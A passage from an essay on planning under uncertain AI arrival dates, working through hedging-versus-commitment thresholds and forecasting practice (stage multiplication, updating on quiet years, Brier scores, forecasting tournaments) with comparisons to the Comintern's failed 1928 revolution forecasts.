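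Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that talk of imminent doom has drawn attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. He also thinks it has made AI companies more powerful by making their unkept promises more credible. The charge that people oversold the technology looks weaker after a year in which AI solved a Millennium problem. But the worry about credibility does not depend on that charge, because earlier false alarms can lead people to ignore a correct warning, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

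Expecting AI early can also lead people to abandon long projects. Founding a research field can take a decade, and Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have much influence. He once thought he had no time to write another, but now considers that a mistake. He sees only about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps roughly 80 per cent of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI. Someone who put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60 per cent would expect the book to lose far more of its value, so Ord's advice depends on his dates too.

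Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares what people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people kept control of AI, the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more with automation around 2035 than with automation in 2027, mainly because there would be less danger of a few people seizing power. A researcher would therefore need to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about one and a half percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 case.

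The note concludes that experienced researchers and policy specialists may well meet that standard, since they can start at once and few others can. Donors often cannot meet it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year. Two people who agree about the date can therefore sensibly do different things. Some preparation for later arrival dates also has to begin now, such as helping to build a community of AI safety researchers in China.

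Commitments that people cannot undo do the most harm, as the KPD found in 1933. A foundation that spends its whole endowment on an emergency in 2027 will have nothing left in 2032. A company that delays a training run can still start it later, though it may have lost its lead. A long pause would be harder on patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some patients would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

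### A worked example

Suppose a small foundation wants to reduce the dangers of AI and is choosing between two plans. Under the all-in plan, it spends all its money in the next year on urgent work, such as helping companies protect their models from theft. Under the hedged plan, it spends part of its money that way and the rest on training researchers, which takes years to produce results. The points below are invented and stand for how much good each plan does.

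| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| All-in plan | 100 | 20 |
| Hedged plan | 70 | 80 |

Let *p* be the chance that AI comes early. The average result of each plan, weighted by the chances, is:

all-in: 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*

hedged: 70*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 10*p*

The two plans average the same score when *p* is two thirds. If the foundation thinks early and late are equally likely, the all-in plan averages 60 points and the hedged plan 75, so it should hedge. It should still hedge if it thinks AI has a 60 per cent chance of coming early.

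Now suppose the hedged plan would do very little good in the early case, because half-finished security is hardly better than none. If it scores 10 there instead of 70, its average becomes 80 − 70*p*, and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The foundation should now go all in at a 45 per cent probability of early AI, although it still thinks late AI is more likely. Its decision can change even if its forecast stays the same, because being unprepared now has worse consequences.

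There is a quicker way to find the threshold. Going all in gains something if AI comes early and loses something if it comes late, and

threshold = loss if late ÷ (loss if late + gain if early)

In the original example, the loss is 80 − 20 = 60 and the gain is 100 − 70 = 30, which gives 60 ÷ (60 + 30), or two thirds. The next table changes one score at a time.

| Change to the original example | Loss if late | Gain if early | Chance of "early" needed to go all in |
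|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Hedged plan scores 10 if AI comes early | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Hedged plan scores −200 if AI comes early | 60 | 300 | 17% |
| All-in plan scores 60 if AI comes late | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All-in plan scores −100 if AI comes late | 180 | 30 | 86% |

The last two rows show the effect of reversibility. If the foundation can stop halfway and save most of its money, it loses little by committing everything too soon, and a 40 per cent chance is enough to justify doing so. If a mistake would ruin it and damage its allies, it needs to be 86 per cent sure. The KPD's tactics carried the risks described in the last row, but its leaders acted as though they could reverse course with little loss.

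Whether two real forecasters would act differently depends on the threshold. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. With a threshold of 67 per cent, both would hedge, unless Kokotajlo's figure was above 67. With a threshold of 40 per cent, only Kokotajlo would go all in. If being unprepared scores minus 200, both should go all in, and they have little reason to argue about the date. The two men largely agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, although Patel had expected a debate and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

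Planners should use the probability of the event they are planning for. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings at Anthropic concern the automation of AI research and don't address whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. A foundation worried about the theft of an automated researcher should use the probability that AI research is automated. If it fears only superintelligence, it should use the probability of superintelligence, which is lower.

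The scores need as much scrutiny as the probability. Anyone can justify an all-in plan by giving the early disaster a bad enough score. At minus 10,000 points, a probability well under 1 per cent would be enough to justify it. Communists in 1928 also believed that the stakes were enormous. The calculation helps only if people imagine the outcomes in the late column, where their plan turns out to have been a mistake, as carefully as those in the early column.

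It also doesn't show which drastic plan to choose. People who expect AI to arrive early can call for a pause or try to build it before a rival does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race while setting a good example encourages other companies to race too. If he is right, committing fully to speed makes the early date more likely, and the foundation's table no longer works because *p* depends on what people choose.

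### Planning for more than one date

A median date alone is a poor basis for a plan. Ord breaks down an earlier forecast of Kokotajlo's by American presidential term. The forecast gave transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the present term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being unprepared.

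Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Few plans meet both requirements, and he has seen none that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. A group can meet them more easily than a person can, because one researcher can work only on emergencies while another starts a doctorate. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk, as a group, focus too much on early dates, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are doing.

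A pause is harder to carry out piecemeal, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a competitor. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted "the option to buy time" rather than the slowdown itself, and said that the world still lacks the technical and political means to use that option.

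In the foundation's table, such an option would raise the hedged plan's score in the early case and lower it only slightly in the late one. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support it without agreeing on a date. But it has to be built before anyone needs it, and if Kokotajlo's dates are right, there may be only a few months left to do that.

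## How to state and test a forecast of timing

The foundation's choice between going all in and hedging depended on *p*, the chance that AI comes early. If *p* is estimated carelessly, the decision is unreliable, however careful the rest of the reasoning. Forecasters can do several things to state such a probability more honestly and make it easier to check, and most of them take little effort.

### Multiplying the steps

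If an event needs several things to happen first, its probability is the product of the chances of each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Revolution in a Western country in 1928 needed an economic breakdown, workers who turned against the existing order, a communist party they would follow, and a successful seizure of power. Suppose a communist had given these steps the illustrative chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2:

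0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent

None of the steps looks hopeless, but the chance that all of them happen is about one in thirty. The slump should therefore have changed this communist's mind only a little. Once the breakdown has happened, its chance becomes 1, but the product rises only to 4 per cent because the doubtful steps are as doubtful as before.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. A communist judging in 1928 whether the KPD could lead a mass strike would have pictured a party with members in the factories, but once the slump came, most of its members were out of work. Assuming the earlier steps can also raise the chance of a later one. Someone estimating whether AI will learn to choose good experiments should assume that AI has already taken over the programming, which probably improves its chances.

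Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages often makes an event look far too unlikely, and calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each of six stages to the Republican nomination, or about 2 per cent overall. When Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would win the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

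Yudkowsky thinks part of the trouble is that people who only imagine Trump winning the early stages revise their picture of him less than people who watch it happen. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look impossible by adding more stages. If the communist's four chances were 0.9, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.35, the product would be 11 per cent, more than three times the first answer.

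A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Suppose, again for illustration, that there was a separate 10 per cent chance of revolution through war. If the two routes are independent, the chance of at least one leading to revolution is 1 − (0.968 × 0.9), or about 13 per cent. The Comintern expected revolution through war.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the probability he gave each step did assume that the earlier steps had happened, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One former participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of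 steps all the time.

The arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is about the numbers people put into it. A chain is most useful for finding the step that contributes most of the uncertainty. The total needs checking against a separate estimate, such as one based on how often similar events have happened.

### Years in which nothing happens

Each year that passes without the event is evidence that it will come late rather than soon. Suppose the event has a 40 per cent chance of happening each year under a "soon" theory and a 5 per cent chance under a "late" theory. The chance of three years without it is then 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, under the "soon" theory and 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, under the "late" theory. Three years without the event are therefore about four times as likely under the "late" theory.

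Someone who starts out 80 per cent sure of "soon" gives it odds of 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by four makes them even, so the person's confidence falls to about 50 per cent. If the person starts out 99 per cent sure, the odds are 99 to 1, and dividing them by four leaves about 25 to 1, which is still 96 per cent.

| Belief in "soon" at the start | Belief after three years without the event | Years until belief falls to one half |
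|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | about 1 |
| 80% | 50% | about 3 |
| 95% | 83% | about 6½ |
| 99% | 96% | about 10 |
| 100% | 100% | never |

The person who is still 96 per cent sure has done the sum correctly, but was wrong to start at 99 per cent. Very few people have enough evidence to be that sure about a revolution or a new technology. The Comintern's "iron necessity" belongs in the bottom row, where no number of missed years makes any difference. Sceptics can also start out too sure. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that AI will come late, and then sees progress that is four times as likely if AI is coming soon, will still be 96 per cent sure that it will come late.

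The same calculation shows why an honest forecaster may move the predicted date later. The person who began at 80 per cent gave the event a 33 per cent chance of happening in the first year. After three years without it, that person gives it a 23 per cent chance of happening in the next year. Critics who treat every later date as an admission of error overlook that years without the event can justify the change.

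But the example assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that nothing else happened. Much has happened in AI in recent years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles several times in a year, that may be a reason to expect an automated researcher sooner, even if none arrived that year.

### What counts as the event

People can learn from a year in which a predicted event did not happen only if they agree that it did not happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The survey's median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines, was 2116. The 69-year gap comes from how the question defined the event. Even when the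 definition stayed the same, changing the wording moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Even when a forecaster tries to be specific, people can disagree about whether the forecast came true. In January 2026 the AI blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions for the year, giving five an 80 per cent chance and five a 20 per cent chance, and graded them in August. Some were easy to grade. Several AI systems had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none had organised a wedding for 100 guests. But two AI models that helped with the grading disagreed about whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and the blog graded that prediction as unclear.

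The hardest prediction to settle was that AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people objected that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. The author decided that AI had fulfilled the prediction "in spirit", which is reasonable because the author had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. Still, it is safer not to rely on forecasters' memories of what they meant, since Zinoviev remembered his "safely" as a "maybe" within about a year.

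A good resolution criterion states the deadline, the evidence and who will judge the outcome. The prediction about the paper could have been split in two, one about a proof that passes a computer check and one about a paper that a named journal accepts. However, *Planned Obsolescence* notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. If forecasters ask only questions with clear-cut answers, they will measure AI where it is strongest, so they also need questions that a panel of people has to judge.

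### Keeping score

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The forecasts below are illustrative.

| Chance given to the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
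| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A failed 95 per cent forecast receives two and a half times the penalty of a failed 60 per cent forecast. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome also removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 per cent, and says so, expects an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 95 per cent to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36. A logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more heavily, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who says 100 per cent and is wrong.

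Many people judge forecasters by calibration instead, checking whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster can easily pass this test without knowing anything. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster can always make their calibration as good as they like. They recommend the Brier score, where lower is better, because it also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. The forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who says 90 per cent on half the days and 10 per cent on the rest scores 0.09.

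A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even a good forecaster will sometimes give 60 per cent to things that do not happen. This is a problem for forecasts of transformative AI, which can arrive only once. Forecasters can partly solve this by giving the probability of arrival by each of several dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2035, and by making separate predictions about the steps on the way. Each prediction can be scored when its date passes, although the results will be related.

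### Evidence from tournaments

Scoring forecasts lets researchers test whether forecasters can improve. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams predicted political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The winning team ran experiments on its own forecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

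The table gives average scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues use an older form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are halved here.

| Forecasters | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Forecasts made in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.125 | 0.035 |

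In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always says 50 per cent. Training and teamwork both helped, and because people were assigned at random, the gains are hard to attribute to cleverer people choosing to be trained. The superforecasters, who were the top 2 per cent of the previous year, did best by far. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. It is less clear how much of their lead came from working together, since the researchers had also picked them for their accuracy.

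This is good evidence about short forecasts. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Over a few months, most governments stay in office and most potential wars do not start, so forecasts of little change tend to be right. One version of the training warned people against predicting too much change. That advice may make their forecasts less accurate when a technology is speeding up.

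The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests this on longer questions. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, which would give a Brier score of about 0.95. But both groups overestimated carbon removal. They expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they were.

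Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but did not clearly beat this rule. A planner should therefore prefer the median of several people's forecasts to the forecast of one impressive person, and ask anyone who departs from the trend to explain why.

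The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be. Good scores are a reason to take someone's forecasts for next year seriously, but so far they are only weak evidence that the same person's forecasts for 2050 are reliable.

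### Revising on fixed dates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from the same political tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised their predictions often and by small amounts. Weaker forecasters tended to re-enter the same number, or to leave it alone for a long time and then change it a lot.

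Small revisions may not themselves make a forecast accurate. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Frequent revision is the more promising habit to copy, since people who revised often looked up more information and improved over time. Scientific American describes an experiment in which about half the forecasters, chosen at random, had an hour of training. They then revised in smaller, more frequent steps than the others and were more accurate.

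Fixed dates for revising a forecast help because people otherwise tend to revise when the news suits them. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues said they tentatively planned to update their AI forecasts every quarter, and they have roughly kept to that schedule. They revise often, like the best forecasters in the tournament, but their November revision was very large. Whether it was right depends on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic.

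A timetable is not enough by itself. The ECCI also met regularly to review the world situation, and it repeatedly announced that events had confirmed its line. It had given no number, so nobody could see whether its confidence had changed. A useful revision shows the old forecast beside the new one and separates what the forecaster has learned from any change in the question. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026, when it began to assume no deliberate slowdown.

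### Naming the evidence in advance

Trotsky's "working hypothesis" had no fixed trigger for changing course. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose such triggers beforehand. They say planners should reconsider any assumption that powerful AI is far away if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or if it automates more than half of AI research.

The second trigger needs a clearer definition before anyone could use it. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but whether that is close to half of AI research depends on how much of the research consists of such tasks. A government that waited for the figure to pass 50 per cent would first have to decide whether it meant the share of these tasks or the share of all AI research.

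Evidence that would separate two theories is also surprisingly hard to find. In July 2025 some of the people behind AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. A joint essay published in Asterisk that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists what they agreed on. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

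An observation helps decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If, for example, one side gives a result a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 20 per cent, seeing that result triples the odds in favour of the first. The two groups said they were still working on measures that would distinguish between the futures they forecast.

Their agreement did not last long. Within a year AI agents had solved a Millennium problem, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The essay does not specify whether a mathematical proof counts as new science. If it does, both sides predicted new science too late, and the result cannot settle the argument between them. But it should make both less sure about what AI would be unable to do.

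### Protecting the forecaster

Varga followed some of these practices and still had to defend himself in 1929. The people who use a forecast should not be able to punish the person who makes it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that universities, charities and governments all be able to test influential models. If one funder loses patience, others can carry on. Complete independence is hard to achieve. For example, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.

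Forecasters outside the AI companies also have less information, because the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside those companies. Sarma and colleagues expect each company to be reluctant to publish this evidence alone, for fear of rivals and regulators, and suggest that the companies agree on common measures. Employees could also submit their forecasts anonymously, and someone outside management could publish the full spread of answers, though colleagues in a small team might still guess who wrote what.

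Forecasters should be scored on accuracy even when they are protected from punishment. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied paid forecasters the same regardless of accuracy, but ranked the best on public leader boards. Forecasters could lose standing by being wrong, but not income, and nobody lost anything for predicting something unwelcome.

Separating the prediction from the decision also helps. Sarma and colleagues think officials have often neglected forecasts because they cannot see from a single probability what their choices would change. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a dangerous system if companies pause and the chance if they do not. Officials would still have to choose, but they would have less reason to treat an early date as an endorsement of a particular policy.

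### The bias in choosing a famous failure

The Comintern comparison needs caution because it attracts attention for how badly the forecast failed and how many documents it left. Suppose that 70 of 100 forecasts of some great change fail, and that historians write about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, because a change that has happened soon seems obvious. A reader would find 35 failures and three successes, and would conclude that such forecasts fail 92 per cent of the time instead of 70.

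AI also has famous failed forecasts. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should discount AI forecasts because earlier ones had been too optimistic. He checked the original sources and found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some forecasts from those years were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978.

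But people have exaggerated several of the best-known failures. They often quote Simon as saying in 1960 that within 20 years machines could do "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in work that involves rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. A magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable, even giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

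Most researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed such machines as a prospect for the coming decades. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. In 1984, AI researchers themselves warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high.

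Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts previously used to study the field's record. About 70 per cent came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He called the collection "not particularly diverse", warned that it might be heavily biased because most of the forecasts were easy to find, and drew no strong conclusion from it.

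Later events have supported his caution. Someone who decided in 2016 that AI forecasts are usually too early, and added a few decades to each, would have made many of the past decade's predictions less accurate. Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower progress in mathematics than AI made. Sarma and colleagues report that forecast dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, though these shifts are less independent than they look, since everyone was reacting to the same new systems.

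Judging forecasts only by the past decade is as misleading as judging them only by 1957, because the past decade is also a selected sample. Progress was unusually fast, and the dates set by the boldest forecasts, of AI that can do everything people can, have not yet arrived.

A fairer test would choose forecasts by date and place before anyone looked at how they turned out. For Germany in the late 1920s, it would include the Comintern's incorrect forecast of revolution, Tasca's judgment that the country's economic recovery was sound, and Varga's correct forecast of a crisis.
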